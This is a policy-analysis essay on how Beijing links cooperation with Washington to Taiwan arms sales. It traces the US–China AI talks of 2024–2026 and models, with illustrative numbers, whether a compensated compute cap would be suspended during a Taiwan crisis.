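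Legal assistance fits the pattern less well, because Beijing also wants foreign help recovering money that people have moved out of China. The military channels look like the clearest exception. The Diplomat judged that stopping defence officials from working out how to communicate was "just as harmful to Beijing". Finkelstein (2023), of the research organisation CNA, wrote that avoiding an incident was the one thing the Pentagon and the PLA agreed on. If a collision at sea could start a war between the two countries, both need the meetings that help prevent collisions.

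Many Chinese strategists weigh the drawbacks differently. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing sees safety arrangements as "seatbelts for speeders" because American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese ones don't operate close to America's. In this view, the arrangements let American forces behave more dangerously because they feel protected. Hu Bo of Peking University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that a great power managing a crisis also wants to limit its adversary and keep its own forces free to act. Jacob Stokes, the Washington security analyst, told The Express Tribune that China wants the United States to feel worried and change its operations as a result.

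This reasoning makes the military channels fit the rule, but if we can always infer from a suspension that Beijing thought it had little to lose, no case could count against the rule. Testing the rule requires independent evidence of which channels Beijing values.

Beijing seems to keep a safety channel open when it fears for its own forces and to close one when it thinks that only Washington is anxious. In autumn 2020, PLA analysts convinced themselves that the United States was about to attack Chinese forces for domestic political reasons. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing took the call. China has also agreed to at least six hotlines along its disputed border with India, where troops have clashed, and local commanders can use them to speak to each other immediately. But in February 2023 Beijing refused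 a call about the balloon over the link that Milley had used.

Bureaucracy also contributes to the silence. Chinese officers rarely speak to foreigners before the top leadership has settled on a position, and the procedure for arranging a call allows 48 hours for a reply. This could explain an unanswered call during any crisis, but it cannot explain why Beijing would formally cancel an annual meeting that was months away.

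Not all Chinese specialists accept the seatbelt argument. Hu Bo himself has proposed a hotline between theatre commanders, and another scholar, Liu Mei, wants one between the coast guards. Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* describes Zhang Tuosheng, an expert at a Chinese think tank, as a frequent advocate of better security dialogues with Washington. In practice, sceptics of such channels have the stronger position. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the PLA's National Defence University, argue that hotlines cannot resolve the deeper conflict between the two countries, which is close to what officials say about political foundations.

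The nuclear consultations fit the rule because Beijing had shown little interest in them, so it lost little by halting them. Freeman and McFarland recount an argument by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University that Beijing cares more about building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, than about reassurance. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier talks between the two countries' experts.

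Even if the rule describes what Beijing cuts, it does not predict when. In February 2026, two months after the record arms package, American and Chinese officials met in Colorado to work on drug trafficking, according to Inkstick. Washington still wanted this cooperation badly, so by the rule it was an obvious target. Beijing may have spared it because suspending it would have put lower American tariffs at risk. On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi had agreed that China would further restrict exports linked to fentanyl in exchange for those lower tariffs (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, 2025, in *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China*).

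If that is why Beijing held back, compensation can protect a channel as well as expose it. But this is a single case, and Beijing had wider reasons for restraint. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, thinks Chinese leaders want a period of calm to make their country less dependent on American technology and better able to withstand pressure. He expects them to concede as little as possible for it. If China felt more self-sufficient, it would have less to lose from a suspension and might not spare trade next time.

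### Drug cooperation as an instrument

Vanda Felbab-Brown, a specialist in illegal economies, has closely studied counternarcotics cooperation, one of the eight channels. In testimony to Congress, published by Brookings in 2023, she argues that China "subordinates its counternarcotics cooperation to its geostrategic relations", while Washington tries to keep the two separate. Beijing helps the police of countries it wants better relations with and refuses the same help when relations worsen. In *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* (Felbab-Brown and Dews, 2024), she calls the 2022 suspension Beijing's "standard script".

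Her account begins well before Pelosi's trip. In May 2019, at Washington's request, China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, which required it to change its laws. It expected Trump to lower tariffs in return, but he did not. It then waited some months to see whether Biden would ease the wider rivalry, but he intensified it. By the end of 2021, Chinese prosecutions had stopped and American drug agents in China could do little. On her account, Beijing had already mostly stopped cooperating because it got nothing in return for the 2019 concession, and Pelosi's visit gave it an occasion to announce this.

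The argument was a good forecast. Felbab-Brown told Congress in March 2023 that cooperation was unlikely to recover unless relations warmed significantly, and it recovered at the Woodside summit that November. She also said that sanctions and indictments were unlikely to change Beijing's behaviour. A year later, in testimony published by Brookings (2024), she gave American pressure part of the credit. Washington had indicted Chinese suppliers, put China on a list of major drug-producing and transit countries, and launched a coalition against synthetic drugs, which nearly 100 countries joined but China did not. This embarrassed a government that takes pride in being tough on drugs. She still thought Beijing had resumed cooperation mainly to stabilise the relationship.

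Zha's article quotes Felbab-Brown's sentence about subordination and treats it as one of many American claims that connect China to deaths in the United States. He replies that the two countries have worked together on drugs for more than four decades and that neither should blame the other for its own fentanyl problem. He argues that cooperation should be "a standard practice" that stays consistent regardless of trade or other disputes. This is an argument about what the two governments should do, so it does not refute her description of what Beijing does. It is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's decision to suspend drug cooperation over Taiwan.

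### Whether linkage over Taiwan has worked

Shattuck, writing in August 2026, thinks Beijing's practice of linking Taiwan to other issues has backfired, and cites Lithuania and the Czech Republic. He argues that the pressure on Lithuania alerted the European Union to the danger of relying too much on China, and that punishing countries over Taiwan has led others to pay more attention to it. Washington could also copy the method, for example by making a trade deal conditional on fewer Chinese military operations around Taiwan. He recommends that Beijing separate Taiwan from the rest of the relationship, but concedes that Chinese leaders may fear looking weak if they do.

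His best examples concern small countries and mostly involve trade or culture. The American record is more mixed. Suspensions have not stopped arms sales, but Hass reports that Trump blames Taiwan for tension in the strait and wants to keep it from obstructing his goals with Xi. Members of his administration reply that he has approved more arms for Taiwan than any other president. Chinese officials looking at 2026 could still reasonably conclude that years of penalizing Washington for supporting Taiwan had begun to work.

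### Whether Washington does the same

The United States also cancels meetings when it is angry. Finkelstein writes that both governments have at times cut military ties "to signal displeasure", and Washington did so after the Tiananmen Square killings and the 2001 aircraft collision. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the surveillance balloon, and he did not go until June. The trip would have covered many subjects unrelated to the balloon, so postponing it was a mild form of punitive linkage.

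Trump went much further in February and March 2025, when he imposed additional tariffs totaling 20% on Chinese goods and cited fentanyl as the reason. Beijing rejected this link between trade and drugs, which was an awkward position for a government that had suspended drug cooperation over Taiwan. In practice it accepted the link that October, when it agreed to tighten export controls in return for lower tariffs.

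The two countries' practices still differ in important ways. After the balloon incident, Washington postponed a diplomatic visit but tried to use the military channel, and Beijing refused the call. The Biden administration also tried to protect drug, climate and nuclear talks from other disputes, whereas Beijing rejects that separation in principle. This difference has narrowed under Trump, who seems willing to link almost anything to tariffs.

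Washington has also sometimes been clearer about its conditions. Beijing could obtain relief from Trump's fentanyl tariffs by controlling exports of particular chemicals, although Washington kept the right to decide when it was satisfied. Beijing's conditions for resuming the nuclear talks were much vaguer.

The most important difference is what prompts the suspensions. Washington suspended contacts after events that neither government could have predicted, such as a massacre and a collision, whereas Beijing usually suspends them over arms sales to Taiwan, which American law commits Washington to continue.

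## US–China AI talks and the Taiwan condition, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on any limit to compute. Beijing has never publicly suspended AI talks over Taiwan, but the two governments held almost no AI talks before September 2026.

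The United States announced several arms sales to Taiwan in 2024, when the first AI contacts were under way. In 2026, as the contacts multiplied, it held back a package larger than any it had sold Taiwan before. The hold may have made the AI talks possible. Alternatively, Trump may have had other reasons for it, and both governments may have discussed AI because the technology worried them.

### Geneva, and the second round that never took place

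Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks at Woodside in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two accounts differed over grievances, with the Americans raising the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protesting against limits on their access to AI chips. China-US Focus records no decisions or joint statement.

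The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Washington sent officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technology, and treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's team, with the technology agencies in support. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen the climate talks, which it had already suspended once over Taiwan.

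Yet Beijing discussed AI in Geneva even though Washington had announced two arms sales to Taiwan in the previous six months. According to American testimony, Beijing was declining further talks on nuclear arms at the time.

Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of AI talks when they met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, six weeks after China had suspended nuclear consultations because of Taiwan. Wang also told Sullivan there that the United States should stop arming Taiwan. The Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, mentions the AI talks in the same sentence as a planned call between theatre commanders. The commanders spoke less than two weeks later, but the second round of AI talks never took place.

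The most likely reasons the talks stalled have little to do with Taiwan. In the Brookings podcast transcript *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived unprepared and with different ideas of the agenda. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts so that the talks do not stall as they did in Geneva. Biden also had less than five months left in office when Wang and Sullivan met, and Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving the talks.

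Beijing may still have quietly let the second round of talks lapse because of Taiwan, just as it had ignored American requests for military calls before August 2022. But it could have publicly cited the October 2024 arms sales as a reason, and it did not.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi reached the one substantive agreement on AI from this period in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted by Geopolitechs, they agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese specialists also treat this as a shared position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the "consensus" to Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

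When Xi endorsed the principle on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima, China had suspended nuclear consultations with the United States four months earlier, and Washington had announced up to $2 billion in arms for Taiwan only weeks before. Days after the Lima meeting, China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart and cited Taiwan as the reason, as Robertson reported.

The agreement was easy to make even at a tense time because it set up no meetings or inspections and required neither side to give up weapons or chips. It also left harder questions open. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would still have to agree on which uses to forbid. The Lima agreement shows that a dispute over Taiwan need not block a statement of principle, but a compute cap would require much more of China.

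### The dialogue that Beijing announced first

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, officials in both countries grew more worried in April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Trump went to Beijing the following month, and on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

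Washington was slower to commit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the week after the summit, found no matching American statement. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, and expected the two countries to agree on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

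Each government's first public account of the visit left out something the other had stressed. Xi had told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between them, but the White House fact sheet did not mention the island, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* points out.

Several Chinese scholars published their hopes for the dialogue that month. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and suggested narrow steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocity, and wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" systems of risk assessment and technology review that the United States had defined alone. American inspectors of Chinese data centres would meet the same objection. In AI Safety China's summaries, none of these scholars makes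 restraint over Taiwan a condition. But they were arguing for talks, so they had good reason not to bring up Taiwan, the subject most likely to end them.

Bessent said the dialogue could begin within four to eight weeks. It took about four months.

### The threat to cancel Xi's visit

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due at the White House, The Straits Times carried a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency that China had warned Washington about new arms sales to Taiwan and intended to cancel the meeting if Trump approved any beforehand. Kyodo cited several unnamed people familiar with the US–China relationship. China had not yet officially confirmed the visit, so it could have canceled without publicly breaking a promise.

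The threat was well chosen because, according to the same report, Trump placed great importance on the summit and seemed eager for diplomatic successes before the midterm elections in November. Reuters sources, cited in The News International's *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (2026), expected Xi to use the visit to press Trump to halt the sales under the 1982 communiqué.

Trump approved no new arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi arrived on 23 September. The threat may have worked, but the arms package had already waited for months, and Trump may have had no plan to release it that September. On the day Xi landed, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sales were still under review and that the United States had to balance them against its own needs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026).

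### AI joins the trade talks

The new AI dialogue began at a trade meeting in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's arrival. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, unless the ministry meant the first dialogue under the May agreement. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

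China's diplomats led its team in Geneva, but its trade negotiators led it in New York. This could matter in a crisis, because Beijing spared trade talks in August 2022. AI talks may be safer with officials whose work Beijing has an economic reason to protect. But the AI talks may also be easier to trade against tariffs and chip licences, and a dispute over either could then disrupt them.

The summit produced a slightly firmer structure. A White House fact sheet issued late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to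 exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November.

Both governments announced the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, either government could stay silent by saying that nothing reportable had happened. No public report appears to confirm that officials held the November exchange, although the presidents discussed AI that month.

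On the day he met Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In late 2026 the American government was at least as large an obstacle to a compute cap as China's.

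### The $14 billion arms package

Taiwan was waiting for American weapons while these talks went on. In January 2026, Congress informally cleared a package worth about $14 billion, including air defence missiles and the systems that fire them. It would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan, ahead of the $11 billion package of December 2025, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). No formal notification to Congress was publicly known by the end of November.

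Accounts differ on when the delay became deliberate. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, in their German Marshall Fund article of 9 November, say the package has not moved since January. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the United States paused the deal after the May summit, where Xi had pressed Trump to stop the sales. Trump said after that summit that he was undecided. *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales* (Blanchard and Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government said a week later that nobody in Washington had told it of a delay. These accounts are consistent if the package was in a queue until May and Trump then chose to hold it.

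Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican and an ally of Trump, said on 4 August that the package would go to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). The package did not go to Congress soon, which casts some doubt on his prediction about arms sales.

The administration says American forces need munitions for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. That is a reasonable excuse for not shipping missiles but a weaker one for not notifying Congress, because notification comes early in a process that usually takes years. Taiwanese media say, for example, that the United States should have delivered 66 F-16 fighters to the island in 2024, and in September 2026 Taiwan's defence minister said only that they were ready for delivery. Washington could have notified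 Congress of the new package and still supplied its own forces first.

Trump has also given a different explanation. In remarks that Glaser and Munk quote, he treats the sales as a "negotiating chip", says the package is "in abeyance" and confirms that he and Xi have discussed it at length. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the Six Assurances. They are also an American offer to link the sales to other issues.

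Glaser and Munk think China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, "if not a veto over them". Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm this, but it would be a natural conclusion, because Xi asked Trump to stop the sales in May and six months later Taiwan still had no package. Glaser and Munk add that worries about losing Beijing's cooperation were often behind the three earlier pauses in arms sales since 2005. One of those pauses ended with the October 2008 notification, which led to a suspension of cooperation.

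Xi has not gotten everything he wanted from the hold. At the September summit he urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", but Trump did not adopt the phrase, which is stronger than the traditional US position of not supporting independence.

### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Before the meeting, ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) suggested that Taiwan would not dominate it. Afterwards, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI.

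The American version comes from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

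The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes one sentence about AI to Xi, who said the two countries should communicate about safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article doesn't mention guardrails or military AI, and it still calls the technology artificial intelligence, two months after the White House said both leaders had agreed to change the name.

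Bessent's account and Xi's sentence are compatible, since a military that keeps AI under human control would presumably not let it start an attack. But if the Chinese government does not call the military understanding an agreement, it is less accountable for breaking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A "major military operation" could mean many things, while the Lima statement of 2024 named one decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

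Immediately after its sentence on AI, Xinhua reports that Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, so that the issue would not badly disrupt relations between the two countries. Xi did not say that AI talks would stop if Trump did otherwise, but his warning covered the whole relationship, with no exception for them. Xinhua then reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence. That is the old American wording, so even by Beijing's own account, Xi had not yet obtained the stronger wording.

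### Does AI cooperation rest on restraint over Taiwan?

Setting the AI talks beside the arms sales shows why this is hard to answer.

| Date | Step on AI | Arms sales to Taiwan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First talks, in Geneva | Two announced in the previous six months |
| August 2024 | Agreement on a second round | Nuclear talks suspended over recent sales |
| November 2024 | Understanding on nuclear weapons | Up to $2 billion announced weeks earlier |
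| May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue | $14 billion package awaiting notification |
| September 2026 | First exchange and incident channel | Package on hold, summit under threat |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and military understanding | Package still on hold |

The last three rows give some support to the view that AI cooperation depends on US restraint in arming Taiwan. The talks revived after two years of almost no activity, and every step came while Washington was holding back weapons that Beijing did not want Taiwan to have. China reportedly made the September summit explicitly conditional on no new arms sales. CSIS judged in May that Beijing wanted to hold off new tariffs and export controls while encouraging Washington to put pressure on Taiwan, which suggests that Chinese leaders see these issues as parts of one negotiation.

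The first three rows count against this view. In 2024 Beijing held AI talks with the United States, agreed to meet again and endorsed a joint principle while the sales continued. In May 2026 it agreed to the new dialogue only five months after the $11 billion package. China also has its own reasons to talk. David Edelman, an MIT technology policy specialist with years of experience in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says in the Brookings podcast that such talks rest on "mutual interest" and not on trust. He has heard Chinese counterparts say that AI is moving too fast for even their government to keep up. If they mean it, Beijing would lose something by ending the dialogue.

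Beijing may care more about chips than about Taiwan when it decides how far to go in AI talks. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argued that tighter controls would make technical talks on safety harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety, which is close to the bargain behind a compensated cap. MacCarthy and Schonander would instead keep export controls out of the dialogue, so that it stays a modest exchange of technical practice.

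Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened chip restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, which put Triolo's argument to the test. Beijing still went ahead with the summit and talked about AI. That is some evidence that the dialogue can survive a serious grievance, even one about AI. But Beijing had a tariff deal to protect, and it may value American chips less than it used to. Bessent said after the summit that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could buy under licence.

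The evidence best fits an indirect link between Taiwan and the AI talks. China reportedly threatened to cancel a summit over Taiwan, but nobody has reported a threat to end the AI dialogue itself. In 2026, however, the presidents' meetings have driven nearly all the progress on AI. The presidents agreed to the dialogue at one meeting and to the incident channel at another, and officials held their first exchange while preparing for Xi's visit. If Beijing had cancelled that visit over an arms sale, the incident channel would probably have been lost too, even if nobody in Beijing had intended to punish Washington on AI.

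A formal notification of the $14 billion package would be the best test of whether China makes AI talks conditional on Taiwan. If Beijing responded with military drills and sanctions on arms makers, as it did in December 2025, but its officials kept meeting the Americans on AI, the two issues would look separate. If it cancelled a leaders' meeting but kept the officials' dialogue and the incident channel running, Taiwan would affect AI cooperation only by disrupting summits. If it suspended the dialogue and named arms sales as the reason, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024, it would clearly be making AI talks conditional on Taiwan.

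Even that last result would need careful interpretation, because Beijing has probably used Taiwan before as an excuse to leave talks it did not want. It would help to know whether the AI dialogue had been going well beforehand and whether Beijing also halted other channels. If it stopped AI talks but kept up police work on fentanyl, it would be singling AI out, whereas halting everything would only repeat what it did in August 2022. If Trump dropped the package for good and the AI dialogue still stalled, Beijing could not have been waiting for US restraint over Taiwan.

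Glaser and Munk recommend starting with a notification for a small tranche of arms, which would be a milder version of the test. That notification may not come soon. Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought in September that Washington might wait because Trump and Xi had two more meetings that year. The first was in Shenzhen, and the second is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are likely to take up the unfinished tariff cuts. Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Taiwan's Tamkang University, told the Associated Press that the two sides would set Taiwan aside for now but that further arms sales were "inevitable".

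## Whether a compensated compute cap would be suspended in a Taiwan crisis

No compute cap exists, so nobody can check how Beijing treats one when it is angry about Taiwan. The case for expecting a suspension is an inference from how Beijing has treated other kinds of cooperation, and it has four premises:

1. Crises over Taiwan will recur while the cap is in force.
2. Beijing would treat the cap as it has treated other channels.
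3. Suspending the cap would cost Beijing less than it gains.
4. A suspension would do lasting harm.

If the first three premises hold, Beijing will eventually suspend the cap, and the fourth is why that would matter. The first is close to certain for an agreement meant to last ten years. The third is the weakest, because it depends on what China gets for accepting the cap and when.

A crisis here means a dispute over Taiwan that is serious enough for Beijing to consider suspending cooperation, but short of war. A war between the two countries would end the cap regardless of its terms.

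### How many crises a ten-year cap would face

The usual causes of these disputes remain. American law commits Washington to arm Taiwan, and the $14 billion package is still pending. *Arms, chips and communiqués* mentions reports that Trump wanted to delay it until 2028 or 2029, near the end of his term. If he does, a cap signed in 2027 would be a year or two old when the largest American arms sale to Taiwan came up for approval. A ten-year cap would also last through two full presidential terms after Trump's, and his successors may be less willing to hold weapons back.

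Congress could start a dispute sooner. Trump's party suffered losses in the November 2026 midterm elections (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so he will probably have less influence over the Congress that meets in January.

China's conduct also adds to the risk. Shattuck writes that after Pelosi's visit the PLA began crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait almost every day, which ended a tacit arrangement dating from 1955. The China Coast Guard now also operates regularly off Taiwan's east coast. Having more ships and aircraft close together makes a collision more likely, and increased Chinese pressure strengthens the case in Washington for selling arms to Taiwan.

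The chance that the cap lasts its full term without a suspension depends on how often crises occur. Let *h* be the number of crises a year, *p* the chance that any one of them leads Beijing to suspend the cap, and *N* the number of years the cap is meant to last. The expected number of suspensions is then *hpN*. If crises arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of no suspension in *N* years is *e*^(−*hpN*), where *e* is about 2.718.

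Take four crises a decade, so that *h* is 0.4, and a ten-year cap. If half of all crises lead to a suspension, the cap has a 14% chance of surviving unbroken. If only one in ten does, the chance is 67%. These inputs are illustrative, but Beijing's past suspensions give rates to compare them with:

| Basis for the rate | Expected suspensions in ten years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: *h* = 0.4, *p* = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
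| Illustration: *h* = 0.4, *p* = 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Any channel halted over Taiwan, 1995–2026 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Arms-control or nonproliferation talks halted over Taiwan | About 0.9 | About 40% |
| Maritime safety meetings halted over Taiwan since 1998 | About 0.7 | About 50% |

The rate at which China suspended at least one channel is too high an estimate for a single agreement, and the rate for arms-control talks may be too low. But China was not receiving chips or tariff cuts in return for any of these meetings, so all the rates may overstate the risk that it would suspend a compensated cap.

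The estimate of four crises a decade may also be too low. Between August 2022 and November 2026, Beijing suspended something over Taiwan three times, and it responded to the December 2025 arms package with drills and sanctions. These four episodes amount to about one crisis a year. At that rate, even if each crisis had only a one-in-ten chance of suspending the cap, the cap would have only a 37% chance of lasting ten years without a suspension.

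On the other hand, crises come in clusters, which raises a cap's average chance of survival. Suppose that half of all decades have no crises and the other half average eight, so that the overall average is still four. If half of crises lead to a suspension, every cap signed at the start of a quiet decade survives, and so do 2% of the others. Overall, 51% survive, compared with 14% without clustering. But the past four years don't look like the start of a quiet decade.

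The biggest unknown is *p*. It depends on what Beijing would do with the cap when a crisis came.

### Which part of the bargain would go first

A compensated cap has four parts that the two governments could stop separately: the talks between officials who run it, the inspections, the compensation, and the limit itself.

If Beijing suspended anything, it would almost certainly start with the talks, because its past suspensions have nearly always been of meetings. A cap could survive a few missed meetings. Shattuck sees the existing AI dialogue at "immense risk of suspension" if an American politician or the administration acts in support of Taiwan. He adds that these talks have no substitute, whereas Czech piano makers could at least look for another buyer.

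Beijing would probably suspend inspections next. There is no direct precedent, because China has never had American inspectors in its data centres. But like the exchanges Beijing has cancelled, inspections would require Chinese officials to host Americans, would attract attention if they stopped, and could resume after a single announcement. Beijing would also find inspections harder to tolerate than a meeting while Washington was arming Taiwan.

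Beijing might well leave a compute cap formally in force, much as it kept its emissions targets after stopping climate talks in 2022. But it had its own reasons for those targets, and it might have none for a cap it had accepted in exchange for payment. None of the eight channels it cut that year restricted what China could build, so they offer no precedent for Beijing either suspending or keeping such a cap.

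Even if Beijing kept to the limit, Washington could not be sure of it without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. With such a rough idea of China's holdings, an American president could hardly assure Congress that Beijing was complying.

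He would then be under pressure to stop the compensation, and a China that was no longer getting any would have little reason to keep to the limit. So the likeliest way for the cap to fail is in stages, with Beijing making a gesture and Washington's response turning it into a breakdown:

| Part | Who would probably stop it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Beijing, as a protest | Nuclear consultations, July 2024 |
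| Inspections | Beijing, in a more serious crisis | Maritime safety meetings, 2007 and 2022 |
| Compensation | Washington, once it could not verify the limit | American chip controls |
| The limit | Beijing, once the compensation stopped | None |

The best objection to the second premise is that Beijing has mostly suspended things it did not value much. A cap that brought China chips and lower tariffs every year would be worth far more to Beijing than a yearly meeting of defence officials. Beijing did not suspend trade in 2022, and in early 2026, with a tariff deal at stake, it did not suspend drug cooperation either.

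The Shenzhen summit also supports this objection, because it went ahead on the day that new American chip restrictions took effect. Ng reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Beijing also had a trade truce to protect, which ran until 10 January 2027. But the grievance that day was about chips, and Xi might have been less forgiving if Washington had announced an arms sale to Taiwan.

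The objection is persuasive about suspending the whole bargain, but less so about suspending parts of it. Beijing could stop the talks and inspections and hope that the compensation would continue, at least for a while. Whether it would benefit from this depends on how much it values each part.

### What Beijing would gain and lose

Suppose that Beijing compares its gains from a suspension with its losses. It suspends the cap if

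*s* + *cT* > *bT* + *r*

where:

- *s* is the value of the signal, which includes showing resolve abroad and satisfying audiences at home.
- *c* is the yearly burden of the cap, which China escapes during a suspension.
- *b* is the yearly compensation, which China loses during a suspension.
- *T* is the length of the suspension in years.
- *r* is everything else China would lose, such as its reputation as a reliable partner.

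With *s* = 5, *c* = 8, *T* = 1.5 and *r* = 1, the gain from a suspension is 5 + 12 = 17. If the compensation is worth 10 a year, the loss is 15 + 1 = 16, and Beijing suspends. If it is worth 12, the loss is 19, and Beijing keeps the cap. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what the decision turns on:

| Case | Gain | Loss | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10 | 17 | 16 | Suspends |
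| *b* = 12 | 17 | 19 | Keeps the cap |
| Everything paid in advance (*b* = 0) | 17 | 1 | Suspends |
| *b* = 12, graver crisis (*s* = 8) | 20 | 19 | Suspends |
| *b* = 12, three-month suspension (*T* = 0.25) | 7 | 4 | Suspends |
| *b* = 10, larger other losses (*r* = 3) | 17 | 18 | Keeps the cap |

In this example, the cap burdens China by 8 a year and the compensation is worth 10, so China comes out 2 a year ahead. Beijing suspends the cap anyway, because an 18-month suspension forfeits a surplus of only 3 and sends a signal worth 5. Compensation that is just enough to make China sign is therefore not enough to make it stay during a crisis. To prevent the suspension, Washington would have to pay about 11.3 a year.

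Short suspensions are harder to deter than long ones, because China gets the value of the signal at once but loses the compensation month by month. Even with compensation of 12 a year, China would gain from any suspension shorter than a year. Before 2022, every break over Taiwan ended within a year, though Beijing may have had other reasons to keep them short. The formula may exaggerate the problem, since a brief suspension is probably a weaker signal and Washington might be slow to resume the payments.

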